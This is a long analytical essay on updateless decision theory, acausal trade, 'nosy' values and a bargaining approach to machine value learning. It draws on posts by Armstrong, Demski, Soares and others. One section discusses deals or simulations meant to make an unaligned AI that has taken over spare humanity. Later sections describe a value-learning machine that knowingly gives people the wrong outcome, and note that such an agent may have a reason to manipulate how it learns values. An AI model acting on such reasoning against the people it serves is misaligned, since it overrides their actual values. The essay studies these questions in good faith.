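| Updateless about its values, with equal weights | 1/2 × (1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1) = 0.5 | Gives at any d |

The updating agent keeps the unit because B does not exist and so cannot give anything back. The agent that is updateless about the coin has the same values, but it compares policies as if the coin had not yet been tossed. Its calculation is the same as in the case where a coin decided which of two existing agents got the only unit, so the threshold for d is still 1/3.

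So A can have a reason to make music for a music lover who never existed, even though A wants nothing but gardens. The reference entry *Acausal trade* requires each agent to infer some probability that a suitable partner exists, and before the toss that probability was one half. Being updateless about facts can therefore turn an absent agent into a trading partner, without any change in one's values. (A does have to care how many gardens there are in a world where it never exists, which asks more of it than caring about gardens at the far end of the universe.)

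Here d has a slightly different meaning. It describes how much more likely it is that B would have given if A is the kind of agent that gives, rather than how often their actions match, since A and B never both act. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* treats acausal trade as coordination between things in different places, times or possibilities, and cautions that updateless choice makes good use of existing coordination but does not help to establish it. One person deciding what to do on heads and on tails is already well coordinated, but A and B are different agents, and nothing in the coin toss makes them think alike.

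The coin's odds also affect which deals are acceptable. Suppose the coin had a 90% chance of creating A. By giving its whole unit, A would lose 0.9 in expectation and gain at most 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so it would refuse. It could still offer part of its unit. If d is 1 and B would give everything, A gains if it gives less than 1/3 of its unit, and B gains if A gives more than 1/27. The limits would be the same if both agents existed and A had nine times B's resources. A veil agent ignores the odds unless it bases its weights on them.

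### Insurance sold too late

All of this assumes that A has a reason to judge its choice from before the toss. Armstrong (2017) argues in *Acausal trade* that A has no such reason.

Stuart Armstrong's series of posts on the subject starts from a simple model with N rooms. The agent in room i exists with probability pᵢ and wants to maximise its own utility, uᵢ. It can act only in its own room, where it may give up some uᵢ to raise the utility of agents in other rooms. The agents never meet, and may not know who else exists or what the others want.

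In a version with two rooms, an agent gives up x²/2 of its own utility to raise the other's by x, so the first small increase takes almost nothing and each further increase takes more. If both agents certainly exist and reason alike, each raises the other's utility by 1, gives up 1/2 and gains 1/2 overall. If each thinks there is only a probability q that the other exists, each raises the other's utility by q. Each then gives up q²/2 and expects q × q in return, for a net gain of q²/2. At q = 1/2, the net gain is a quarter of what it is when both certainly exist. If A updates on the coin, q is 0 for A and trade stops.

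An agent in this model can trade with someone who might exist, but Armstrong rules out any obligation to agents it might have been. If you maximise one utility function but would have maximised another had things gone differently, you need not give the other any weight. Armstrong acknowledged that without this rule, the theory might reduce to everyone maximising a single utility function, averaged over all the values that agents could have had.

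Armstrong's defence of the assumption starts with Newcomb's problem. A causal reasoner who expects to face the problem can profit by becoming a one-boxer, someone who takes only the closed box, so it will change its own decision procedure if it can. The change is clumsy because the reasoner still sees no way to affect the past. It will take one box if the predictor makes its prediction after the change, but two boxes if the prediction came earlier.

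Functional decision theory, a relative of UDT, treats a choice as the output of a function that may also be running elsewhere. If this agent had that better understanding of correlations, it would see that its choice is linked to old predictions as well as new ones. It could still make money by changing, so it would become a one-boxer in every version of the problem.

Armstrong then considers the same agent in the counterfactual mugging, which it first hears of when Omega tells it that the coin has landed tails. If it had thought about such cases in advance, it would have made itself into an agent that pays. Armstrong allows that there might be philosophical arguments for paying the $100, such as arguments from symmetry, but he sees no profit in it, because the agent was lucky and has no reason to undo its luck.

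A variation replaces the coin with the fact that 17 × 19 = 323. For a moment, the agent may not know whether this is right. Armstrong thinks it should obviously just do the multiplication rather than use that moment to commit itself to paying.

The argument for paying depends on when the agent gets the chance to change. Most agents can change early enough for most muggings, but no agent can change itself before it exists. Suppose Omega tells you that you had a 50-50 chance of being born with values V′, which are very different from your actual values V and seem stupid to you. From the first moment of your life, you gain nothing by serving V′. Armstrong writes, "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late." Even if serving V′ followed from some abstract principle, an agent that refused would never gain by changing its mind.

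This is a strong argument against A's giving, but it has little to do with values. It applies equally to the veil agent and to the agent in the second row of the table, which cares only about its own good. It also applies to any fact settled before the agent first thought about the matter, and the agent's existence is the earliest such fact. The argument works only against someone whose reason for being updateless is profit. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests thinking of updateless advice as something like cooperating with one's past self. On that reading, A need not give, because A had no past self when the coin was tossed.

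A builder may have existed before the toss, though, and could still have sold the insurance then. *Pitfalls of building UDT agents* describes a common argument for UDT: if an agent would want to modify itself to act like UDT "going forward", its builders should have used UDT in the first place. But the deal a builder would choose depends on its own values. If it cares equally about gardens and music, it will make both A and B givers. If it cares only about gardens, it will do best to make A keep and B give. The deal would therefore reflect the builder's values, and A's values would still give A no reason to welcome it.

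### Armstrong's exceptions

Armstrong allows three exceptions, one of which is that someone might simulate the agents before either exists. Suppose the coin tosser simulates A before the toss, and on tails makes B give if the simulated A agreed to give. Agreeing inside the simulation is worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 to A's values and loses nothing, while agreeing outside it loses 1. If A assigns probability s to being the simulation, it should agree when 1.5s > 1 − s, which means s > 0.4. Over many tosses, the simulated A would appear every time and the real A only half the time, so an s of about 2/3 seems reasonable, and A gives.

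This exception fits Armstrong's argument well, since even a causal reasoner with fixed values would agree. But it has the awkward consequence that A would keep if the coin-tosser had predicted A's choice without simulating A, because A could then be sure that it was not in a simulation. Armstrong had previously argued against causal decision theory on the grounds that the predictor's method shouldn't matter, but by 2017 considered that argument wrong.

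Another exception arises when a large network of existing agents has committed to the pre-existence deal and enforces it. A loses 1 unit by giving, so it should give if it expects the network to take more than 1 unit from it otherwise. As Armstrong points out, this makes giving profitable again, so it is not a counterexample. It is also not evidence for the deal, because a powerful enough network could make following any rule profitable.

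Modal realism, the view that other possible worlds are as real as ours, is the most important exception here. If B really exists in a tails world, and A cares what happens there, then A would want a deal with B. Armstrong calls this "just classical acausal trade", because he sees no philosophical difference between another world and a part of our own world that we can't affect. That seems right. If both worlds are real and equally important, an A that updates is back in the original gift case, with the same threshold as an A that thinks only one world is real but judges from before the toss. A very large universe would have a similar effect, because something like B would probably exist far away however the coin landed. The coin version is a separate problem only because it assumes that B exists nowhere.

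Even when the partners are real, an agent that exists by luck may be able to defect from the trade without losing anything. In *Acausal trade: being unusual*, Armstrong points out that distant agents know nothing about you in particular and can only estimate how common agents like you are. Suppose that all humans share a utility function and appoint one person dictator over what to maximise. By coincidence they choose you, and your way of making decisions has no connection to anyone else's. Distant agents will treat humanity the same way whatever you do, so you lose nothing by defecting. If your values also differ from other people's, you had little to gain from cooperating anyway. The community can't plan to benefit in this way, because your appointment would then no longer be a coincidence that distant agents had no reason to expect.

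### Lollipops and paperclips

Richard Ngo, who proposed letting an earlier self choose one's values, was less troubled by claims from worlds that didn't happen. In Ngo's example, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips hard to make in world L, and the reverse is true in world P. You want paperclips, and you are in L. A lollipop maximiser tells you that, before it knew which world it was in, it committed to giving all its resources to paperclip maximisers in P, provided that they would give it all of theirs in L. It now wants you to give it all your resources.

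Ngo observed that you should pay under UDT. Suppose that the two worlds were equally likely, that each agent has one unit of resources in either world, and that a unit makes 3 of the easy good or 1 of the hard one. Paying costs you one paperclip in L, and the lollipop maximiser would have made you three more in P. The stakes are the same as in the coin version, so you should pay if d is above 1/3. The lollipop maximiser says that its gift depended on what you would do, so d is high if it is telling the truth and can predict you.

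Ngo thought this was basically equivalent to accepting claims from worlds in which you would have cared about something easy to make. In both cases you give something up for the sake of something that didn't happen, but the lollipop maximiser offered you paperclips, while a possible self who loves lollipops might have nothing to offer you except its own satisfaction, which is worth nothing by your values. So you can accept the lollipop maximiser's claim and reject your possible self's, just as the agent in the second row of the table gives when d is high and keeps when it is low.

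Martín Soto agreed with Ngo that there is no sharp line between muggings that seem good and those that seem bad, but took this as a warning. An agent that simply maximises expected value will pay for any possibility given enough weight in its prior, and no prior is privileged. It might spend everything it has because someone is offering a good deal in the world where 1 + 1 = 3. Ngo replied that paying sometimes doesn't mean paying always, and that it would be nuts to hand everything to a pain maximiser just because pain had turned out to be easier to create than pleasure. Soto asked what would stop such an agent from paying, and thought that giving it a prior with negligible weight on extreme possibilities would only move the problem into how the agent forms its beliefs.

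Soto's objection applies to both kinds of updateless agent, though it is worse for the one that is updateless about its values. An agent with fixed values gives up a unit of resources only if an improbable world promises a huge amount of what the agent wants and d is high enough for the promise to matter. A veil agent gives up a unit if a possible self merely wants something that takes few resources to make. Suppose one unit can make a million pebbles, and the agent puts a weight of 0.001 on the values of a possible pebble lover, counting each pebble as much as a unit of its own good. Using the unit to make pebbles adds 1,000 to the agent's total, while using it to make its own good adds just under 1. The agent could avoid this by counting each pebble for less, but it would have to choose the scale with such cases in mind.

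In the discussion under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto describes the general trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on more information can respond better to some situations, but others may be able to exploit it. No rule for how much dependence to allow works for every set of beliefs, so agents with different priors may choose incompatible policies. The coin version avoids this because A and B know that the coin was fair. Otherwise, each might think that it had been much more likely to exist than the other. If each puts its own chance at 75%, each will give only if it gets back more than it gives, so no terms can satisfy both, even if d is 1.

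### Is it normal to trade with agents who never existed?

A more recent dispute about such trades concerns takeover by an AI with goals unlike ours. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that if humanity builds an AI it can trust, humanity should run simulations of worlds where an untrustworthy AI took over instead. Each simulated AI that leaves people alive on one planet would get ten planets in reality. An AI that really has taken over might then spare the Earth in case it is in a simulation.

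This is much like Armstrong's first exception. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that the argument should work without simulations or other real universes if the AI is roughly updateless and has a reasonable prior. Such an AI would be like an A that is updateless about the coin. It gives up one planet in a world it controls in exchange for ten planets in a world that didn't happen. If it is sure that humans would have kept their side of the deal, it should agree as long as humanity's earlier chance of success was above 1/11.

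However, the humans who succeed might not want to keep their side of the deal. David Matolcsi wanted to make a commitment now, fearing that a future self who had safely survived would no longer see the point of giving up ten good planets. Wei Dai doubted that the future self would listen. A child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures does not bind the adult. This problem is the reverse of Armstrong's, because humans can make the commitment early enough but have to give up the planets only after they know that they didn't need the protection.

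Greenblatt also suggested an insurance pool, in which civilisations that don't yet know whether they can control their AIs would all agree to spend, say, a thousandth of their resources on rescuing those that fail. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, compared this to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour wanting to join a pool of non-smokers. Greenblatt answered that the smoker would have wanted to join at age ten, before starting to smoke.

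Soares accepted that some pools of this kind might form, but doubted that they would help much. The proposal requires a civilisation to decide without using its knowledge of how competent it is. To Soares this looked like a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. An agent should agree to ignore a fact only if it gains more from the agreement than it would from using the fact. It loses little by ignoring a distant digit of pi, but it would find it hard to ignore its own competence while deciding whether to join. Soares also expected failures to be correlated, so that most members of the pool might need rescuing at once.

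Soares disputed the price but did not object to the principle. Soares rejected the idea that agents pay because they made a commitment when they knew less. In Soares's view, competent civilisations would consider all the ways history could have gone, compare the case where the lucky branches help the unlucky ones with the case where they don't, and prefer the first. Soares wrote that their counterfactuals carry no labels saying "this branch is the real branch". If agents ought to decide this way, it can't be too late to buy Armstrong's insurance, because an agent doesn't have to buy it at any particular time.

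Anthony DiGiovanni, whose doubts about ECL came up earlier, does treat the real branch as special. DiGiovanni cares intrinsically only about the real world, and sees no independent reason why a person's choices at different times should fit one plan. Wei Dai was puzzled that someone who cares only about the real world would ever want to bind their later self, who knows more about which world that is. DiGiovanni replied that the later self has different incentives. Suppose a driver will rescue you from the desert only if they predict that you will pay them once you reach town. Before the rescue, you want to be someone who will pay, but once you are at the cash machine, you are better off keeping the money. In the coin version, A has only ever been in the position of the person at the cash machine, so on DiGiovanni's view it should keep.

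James Faville, in the same discussion, thought that updateless agents would often trade with partners who never existed. Here the partner was the trustworthy AI that humanity might have failed to build. Soares had suggested that, once things had gone badly, the share of quantum branches in which similar people succeeded might be smaller than 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²². Aliens who looked only at that share would find nobody worth trading with. Faville argued that they would use an estimate from before the outcome was clear, when humanity's chance might have been something like 15%. They would discount humanity's offers to reflect that chance, but they would have many more partners to choose from, and some would offer very good terms. However, an agent that trades this way will more often give something up and get nothing in return, so the terms have to make up for that.

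Faville added that this drawback matters more to agents that want to be fairly sure of a tolerable outcome, as people who buy insurance do, than to agents that mainly want as much as they can get. Even a wonderful offer doesn't help the first kind much if it comes from a partner who probably won't exist.

A's choice of whom to deal with can depend on its attitude to risk. Suppose A can give its unit to C, which certainly exists and will return 2 units, or to D, which has a 10% chance of existing and will return 30 if it does. D offers 3 units on average, so an agent that cares only about the average chooses D. If A is cautious, and its utility is the square root of the amount it gets, keeping the unit is worth 1, dealing with C is worth about 1.41 and dealing with D is worth only about 0.55, so A would rather keep its unit than deal with D. If A likes risk, and its utility is the square of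 the amount, dealing with C is worth 4 and dealing with D is worth 90.

But a cautious agent need not avoid every partner who might not exist. In the coin version, B exists exactly when A does not, so B can insure A against the tails world, which has none of A's good unless B makes some. With square-root utility and d equal to 1, the best policy as judged before the toss is for each agent to give three-quarters of its unit. That leaves 0.25 units of A's good on heads and 2.25 on tails, for an expected utility of 1, compared with 0.5 if both keep everything and about 0.87 if both give everything.

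## Values that reach into other possible worlds, and machines that learn values

A and B can trade in the coin version only if each cares about what happens in a world where it never exists. If the coin lands heads, A can make music, but that music has value by B's standards only if B cares about music in a world without B.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, and others call values nosy if they apply even to what happens in possible worlds where the agent turned out to have different values. Values that are not nosy apply only to what happens in the worlds where they are the agent's true values.

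Anyone who applies the veil has to decide whether the values behind it are nosy, because the answer can reverse the advice. In the coin version, the veil agent gave because 3 units of music on heads counted for more than 1 unit of gardens. If B's values are not nosy, music on heads counts for nothing, so the veil agent keeps. The agent that is updateless about the coin but has its own values also keeps, since it no longer cares about the gardens B might have made on tails, and so all three agents keep.

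Values can also be partly nosy. Let n be the weight of a unit of good in a world where the values are not the true ones, relative to a unit in a world where they are. The veil agent gives when 3n > 1, or n > 1/3, while the agent with its own values gives when n × d > 1/3.

Some cases do not depend on n. When Omega asked the garden lover to give up a garden, the hundred concerts would have taken place in the world where the agent loved music, so the veil agent counts them even if the music lover's values are not nosy. In the original gift case, A and B exist in the same world, so n does not matter.

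### Vegetarians, Zeus and HAL

The term came out of a conversation between Demski and Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor. Demski described the problem in a 2018 discussion of how to merge the preferences of several agents. An updateless agent might be unsure whether vegetarianism or meat-eating is right. Its vegetarian values might apply only to meat eaten in the world where vegetarianism is right, or also to meat eaten in the world where meat-eating is right.

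One participant thought the second kind of values, nosy values, made no sense, and parodied them with a man who thanks Zeus for telling him that cows have feelings, then adds that eating them would still be wrong if Zeus had told him they were unfeeling brutes. The reply was that nosy values are pretty much like that, but not obviously irrational. Someone contemplating a mathematically possible universe whose inhabitants have decided that torture is good could reasonably hope that a cosmic ray flips the sign of the inhabitants' utility function.

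A case similar to the parody doesn't involve nosy values. Suppose a computer called HAL correctly reports that cows have feelings. We can say that eating them would still be wrong if a glitch made HAL report that they don't. The cows have feelings in both cases and only the report differs, so this is ordinary reasoning about unreliable evidence. Someone with nosy values, by contrast, objects to eating cows even in a world where the thing that makes it wrong is absent.

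The discussion also led to a practical warning about building an updateless agent with a prior over many possible values. The nosy values will influence what the agent does in our world, even after it has excellent evidence that they are not ours.

### Can an updateless machine learn what people want?

This matters for AI because people find it very hard to write down what they value. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes letting an agent learn its values from its programmers, other people or its surroundings instead. Armstrong points out that an agent that expects to learn new values still acts on its current ones, which may give it a reason to manipulate the learning process.

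An updateless agent can respond to evidence, even though learning sounds like updating. The AI that predicted the colours of balls from an urn did this. The agent only needs responding to be a good policy as judged from its prior, so whether it learns depends on what that prior contains.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) shows how badly this can go. Suppose the prior gives a 50% chance to Earth and a 50% chance to Lizard World, where lizards hand out large rewards to agents whose policy is to behave as an updating agent would. On Earth, a policy of paying in the counterfactual mugging is worth $4,950. If the lizards' reward is worth more than that, the agent refuses to pay Omega on Earth, although it can see perfectly well that it is on Earth. Demski's worry is that an agent needs a broad prior in order to learn, and a broad prior will contain a lot of lizards. (A reader replied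 that some imaginary worlds would reward the opposite behaviour, and Demski agreed that the original wording had overstated the problem, though it seems unlikely that everything would cancel out.)

In the discussion under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, another reader doubted that updatelessness conflicts with learning and gave an example with two envelopes. One contains $100, and opening the other loses $10,000. A long computation reveals which is which. If an ordinary updateless agent has time, it will do the computation and open the envelope with the $100. Otherwise, it will leave both alone. Demski answered with an example about values and worked it out more fully the next year.

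### Rainbows and puppies

*Geometric UDT* describes a case in which people have narrowed human values down to two equally likely possibilities, rainbows or puppies, before switching on a superintelligent machine. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Whichever one humans don't value is worth nothing. The machine needs only three seconds of observation to find out which world it is in.

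| Policy | Expected value, not nosy | Expected value, fully nosy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first column of figures, what the machine makes counts only in the world where people value it. Always making rainbows has a 50% chance of being worth 100, while making what people value is equally likely to be worth 100 or 90. The machine therefore checks which world it is in and makes what people there value, without changing its prior.

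In the second column, rainbows in both worlds count equally under rainbow values, and puppies in both worlds count equally under puppy values. If rainbows are the true values, a policy of always making them is worth 100 + 100 = 200. Half of that is 100, which beats the 95 from making what people value. So the machine makes rainbows even if people want puppies. It knows what they want, but that knowledge doesn't affect its choice. A policy of giving people the wrong thing is also now exactly as good as giving them the right thing, because either way each set of values is satisfied in one universe.

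Demski's two columns are extremes, and n covers the cases between them. If people want puppies, making puppies adds 1/2 × 90 = 45 to the total, while making rainbows adds 1/2 × n × 100 = 50n, so the machine makes puppies as long as n is below 0.9. If the prior instead gives rainbows a 90% chance, puppies add 9 and rainbows add 90n, so the machine makes rainbows once n is above 0.1. With even odds and rainbows worth 1,000, the threshold is 0.09. Only the nosiness of the rainbow values matters here, so puppy values get no protection from not being nosy themselves.

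In 2018 Demski found it plausible that nosiness limits itself, because values that put more of their concern into other worlds have less left for their own. Suppose both sets of values have a fixed amount of concern and put a share k of it into the other world. In the puppy world, puppies now add 45 × (1 − k) and rainbows add 50k, so the machine serves puppy lovers as long as k is below about 0.47. Fixing the amount of concern stops nosy values from gaining influence everywhere at once, but value learning still fails if each set of values spreads its concern evenly, since the true values then get no extra weight in their own world.

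### How values can be about a world that is not real

A utility function assigns a score to a world, so it is not obvious how the puppy world's score could depend on what happens in the rainbow world.

Demski uses one utility function that scores the world by rainbows or by puppies, depending on the fact of "what human values are". This turns uncertainty about values into uncertainty about a fact, so the UDT formula, which allows only one utility function, still applies. The figures of 100 and 90 still involve choosing a common scale. The function also seems to rule out nosy values, because it counts puppies only in the puppy world.

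However, one world can contain facts about another. Someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, or just think hard about what the machine would have done there. If mathematical statements are true or false, mathematics already contains good descriptions of both worlds. Demski calls such facts "windows to other worlds", and a utility function can depend on them. The Game of Life, for instance, is a mathematical rule by which cells on a grid switch on and off. If you care about puppy-like patterns in the Game of Life in the abstract, and not just on the computers that run it, your values are nosy.

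Beliefs can have the same effect without nosy values. Suppose the machine believes that in the puppy world, Omega simulates the rainbow world and creates or destroys real puppies depending on what the machine does there. Then even a machine that cares only about puppies in the puppy world has a reason to care what it would do in the rainbow world. The counterfactual mugging works this way, and this sort of connection gives an agent with fixed values a reason to help others.

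Demski rejects giving nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, even though this would avoid the problem, because human values may well be nosy. For example, people hope that slavery would have been abolished even in a history where everyone had come to approve of it.

### Treating the hypotheses as bargainers

Demski's remedy is to treat the choice between policies as a bargaining problem, with each hypothesis about human values as one of the parties. The disagreement point is what an updating machine would do. The machine then looks for the Nash solution, choosing the policy π that maximises the product of

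E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π₀)

over all the hypotheses Hᵢ. Here E(u | Hᵢ, π) is the expected utility of π if Hᵢ is true, and π₀ is the updating policy. The difference between them is how much Hᵢ gains from the bargain. No hypothesis may lose from it, so people should expect to do at least as well by their true values, whatever those are, as they would with an updating machine.

In the fully nosy example, the updating machine makes what people value, which is worth 100 by rainbow values and 90 by puppy values. To check for a better deal, let x be the share of the rainbow world that goes to puppies and y the share of the puppy world that goes to rainbows.

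Gain by rainbow values = 100 × (y − x)

Gain by puppy values = 90 × (x − y)

One set of values can gain only if the other loses, so there is nothing to trade. Always making rainbows is ruled out because puppy values would lose 90. But any policy with x equal to y ties with the disagreement point, including the perverse one that gives everybody the wrong good. If the machine breaks ties in favour of the disagreement point, or if people care even slightly more about their own world, the result is ordinary value learning.

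The ban on losses is essential because two negative gains multiply to a positive number, as a commenter under *Geometric UDT* noticed. When the values are not nosy, giving everybody the wrong good produces gains of −100 and −90, whose product is 9,000. Without the ban, the formula would rank this outcome above the disagreement point, where the product is zero.

Trade is possible if each world is better at making the other world's good, as in the gift case. Suppose the rainbow world can produce either rainbows worth 100 or puppies worth 270, and the puppy world can produce either puppies worth 90 or rainbows worth 300. With fully nosy values, the four policies give the following results.

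| Policy | By rainbow values | By puppy values | Gains over the updating policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make what people value | 100 | 90 | 0 and 0 |
| Always make rainbows | 400 | 0 | 300 and −90 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 360 | −100 and 270 |
| Make what people don't value | 300 | 270 | 200 and 180 |

The machine now deliberately gives everybody the wrong good. People who love rainbows get a universe full of puppies, and are compensated with many rainbows in a world that isn't real. This is a good deal only if their values are fully nosy, and a disaster if the machine has wrongly concluded that they are.

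Diminishing returns lead to a less alarming trade. If the original figures are kept, but a share s of a world's resources produces 100 × √s worth of rainbows or 90 × √s worth of puppies, the Nash solution splits each world's resources equally between the two goods. This split is worth about 141 by rainbow values and 127 by puppy values. The gain is 41% for both, the same as for two equally common value systems in Treutlein's model of ECL.

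Plain UDT would put 55% of each world into rainbows here, which is close to the Nash solution's equal split. If the rainbow figure were 900 instead of 100, plain UDT would put 99% of each world into rainbows, and puppy values would get about 18 instead of the 90 they would get from an updating machine. The Nash solution would still be an equal split, because it does not depend on the size of the units.

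Every policy chosen this way also maximises ordinary expected utility for some prior. Demski calls this the fair prior, as opposed to the honest prior, which describes what the machine believes. With the square-root figures, an equal split is best for a machine that gives rainbows a probability of 47%, or 9% if rainbows are worth 900. The machine is still updateless, but the bargain has replaced its original 50% with one of these probabilities.

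This puts the fixed-values procedure inside an updateless agent. The agent evaluates a deal separately by each set of values, and accepts it only if it is an improvement by all of them. It doesn't have to estimate a correlation strength, because the same program acts in both worlds and can carry out both sides of the deal. The disagreement point is also easier to find, since the agent can work out what it would do if it updated, whereas an agent practising ECL has to guess what distant strangers would have done. An agent can therefore choose from behind the veil and still refuse to add up the utility functions in a way that makes the outcome score worse on one of them.

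### Objections to the remedy

The bargain depends on which hypotheses are included. If one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another, no deal can help both, as when A and B fought over music. Suppose we add two hypotheses to the square-root example, one that humans love music and one that they hate it. The equal split between rainbows and puppies doesn't affect the amount of music, so neither new hypothesis gains anything. The product of all four gains is then zero, the same as with no deal, and the machine has no reason to prefer the split. Demski confirmed, in reply to a reader, that a single conflicting pair is enough to make the whole bargain fail.

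The repair seems simple for a single pair, since the machine could leave the pair out of the product as long as neither member loses. Demski thinks a harder case will be common with machine learning, in which every hypothesis has an exact opposite and no policy can improve on the disagreement point for everyone. Demski suggests that the machine might bargain only on behalf of a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, designed so that it very probably includes actual human values. Designing the coalition would then require doing some of the work of learning human values in advance.

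If someone splits the puppy hypothesis into two identical halves, the plain product counts its gain twice. Demski offers a version that raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability, so that the two halves together count as much as the original. One commenter feared that this would favour improbable hypotheses when the gains are below 1, but that seems wrong, because changing the units multiplies every policy's score by the same number and doesn't change their ranking.

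One reader objected more fundamentally that the machine had nothing to fix. If both sets of values are fully nosy, the reader argued, it makes no difference which world we are in, so we should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that always making rainbows is right for an agent that values rainbows and puppies equally, but not for one that gives even odds to each being what it truly values. The reader answered that full nosiness seems to remove this distinction. If I don't know whether I value rainbows or puppies, but I want whichever it is in every possible world, then always making rainbows still has the highest expected value.

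Demski's next defence was that we know the bargain is better by our true values, whatever they are. He compared this to the way some statisticians look for methods that work whatever the true frequency in a population is, without first assigning probabilities to it. But the bargain is better than plain UDT, which always makes rainbows, only if puppies are the true values. In that case the bargain gives 90 and plain UDT gives 0. If rainbows are the true values, the bargain gives 100 and plain UDT gives 200. We do know that, by either set of values, the bargain is at least as good as updating, and that it avoids the worst result.

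A very cautious person, or one who refuses to put odds on their own values, could prefer the bargain because its worst result is 90 instead of 0. Demski mentioned the possibility of refusing to set such odds but did not rely on it. Demski first objected that always making rainbows is an avoidable catastrophe for puppy lovers, but then seemed to see the reader's point and accepted that the usual argument for having a machine learn our values assumes that those values are not nosy.

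That concession seems right to me only as a claim about expected value, though the report's question needs no more than that.

Another commenter said the mistake was in how people were modelled. Humans want to follow some good process for working out what they care about, rather than maximise an average over candidate values with fixed probabilities. A properly built AI would follow that process too. If people had no such wish, the commenter thought, updateless reasoning would serve them very well.

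A third proposal, which its author called a cheap fix, would change what the machine wants. Its builders told it to maximise the pattern of values it finds in people "globally", meaning in every possible world. Under this proposal, they would instead tell it to do so locally, so that what it makes in each world matches what it observes there. No hypothesis is then nosy, and making what people value is again the best policy, with 95 against 50.

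The fix works, but it has the same drawback as giving nosy hypotheses a probability of zero. If people do care about other possible worlds, a machine with local preferences ignores that part of their values. It would also refuse a trade in which each world makes the good that the other values, even if everyone's nosy values favoured it. Demski suggested calling hypotheses that are not nosy "nice neighbors", and a reader objected that such neighbours don't care if everyone around them is being tortured.

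### Which facts should count as facts about values?

*Coherent Care* (Demski, 2026) extends the bargaining idea beyond value learning. An agent makes many decisions at different times and with different information, and Demski thinks a shared purpose is what makes them the decisions of one agent. They should not work against each other, but they need not all serve the same utility function, because the agent's beliefs about what it ought to care about may change over time.

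Demski represents this moral uncertainty by dividing the possible worlds into groups, and requires a policy such that no other policy is better for one group without being worse for another. If all the worlds are in one group, the agent has no moral uncertainty and follows plain UDT. If each world is its own group, the agent treats every fact as a fact about what matters, and may update on everything.

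In the counterfactual mugging, an agent that puts heads and tails in one group gains $4,950 on average by paying Omega, so it pays. If it puts them in separate groups, with refusal as the disagreement point, paying gains $10,000 for the heads group and loses $100 for the tails group. The tails group gets nothing in return, so there is no bargain and the agent refuses. Demski allows this for an agent that wants its utility in the real world and whose moral uncertainty includes how the coin landed. Demski says the proposal is not completely worked out, and it leaves open how an agent should choose the groups.

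An agent that separates heads from tails can still help someone who never existed. In the coin version, suppose that one program decides for whichever of A and B exists, and that both have fully nosy values. Each set of values gets 1 unit if the program always keeps and 3 if it always gives, so the program gives. The same agent would therefore refuse Omega's request for $100 but make music for B.

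## Testing whether a remaining difference is only verbal

Veil agents and bargainers have given different answers in many cases, but this does not yet refute Christiano's suspicion that the two ideas differ only in wording. Most of the disagreements arose when the veil agent used equal weights, which it does not have to do. With other weights, it might do exactly what a bargainer does.

### Dropping the disputed words

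David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. His first example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it requires getting behind the squirrel's back. Once everyone has distinguished these two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

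Chalmers's test is to ban the suspect word and see whether the parties can still state some part of their original disagreement without it. If they can, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and if they can't, it probably was.

Suppose Vera describes A as updateless about its values, while Ivan describes A as having its own values and acausal influence on B. If they stop using the words "updateless", "acausal", "veil" and "values", they can still ask whether A should give when its giving makes B no more likely to give. If Vera answers yes and Ivan answers no, they really disagree. If they give the same answer to this and every similar question, they probably hold the same view and describe it in different words. Chalmers stresses that the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive dispute between another pair. So Christiano's suspicion could be right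 about only some of the people who use these phrases.

When a word has two possible meanings, Chalmers suggests giving each a subscript. Let caring₁ about B's good mean wanting it for its own sake, and let caring₂ mean producing it because that makes a return more likely. Vera and Ivan may agree that A cares₂ about B's good but disagree about whether A also cares₁. They could then look at what A does when no return is possible.

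The test can mislead in both directions. For example, two people may seem to agree only because they use a word differently. Vera and Ivan might both say that A should be updateless, when Vera means about values and Ivan means about coin tosses. They would discover the difference only when Omega asked A to give up a garden for a music lover's hundred concerts.

People can also still disagree when they have no words left to state the disagreement. Chalmers's example is a Kantian and a consequentialist who disagree about which acts are right. If they can't use "right", they will argue about what people ought to do. If they can't use "ought" or any other moral word either, they can no longer state their disagreement. Chalmers does not conclude that it was verbal, because "ought" may be a bedrock term, one so basic that nobody can explain a dispute about it in simpler terms.

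He thinks people can rarely make this defence. If two people agree on everything else about a vehicle but disagree about whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word "car". "Updateless about values" seems more like "car" than "ought", because we can replace it with five steps and a formula. But Vera and Ivan could agree on the steps, the formula and all the consequences, and still disagree about whether A ought to follow the steps.

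Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute would be to declare it over. If Vera and Ivan did this too early, after wrongly diagnosing their dispute as verbal, they would stop discussing whether to help agents who have nothing to offer.

### Redescribing a bargain as a weighted sum

Another test is to compare what the two procedures recommend. A fair comparison covers many cases and lets the veil agent use whatever weights fit best. Both kinds of agent give in the original gift case, so someone who saw only that case might conclude that the procedures are the same.

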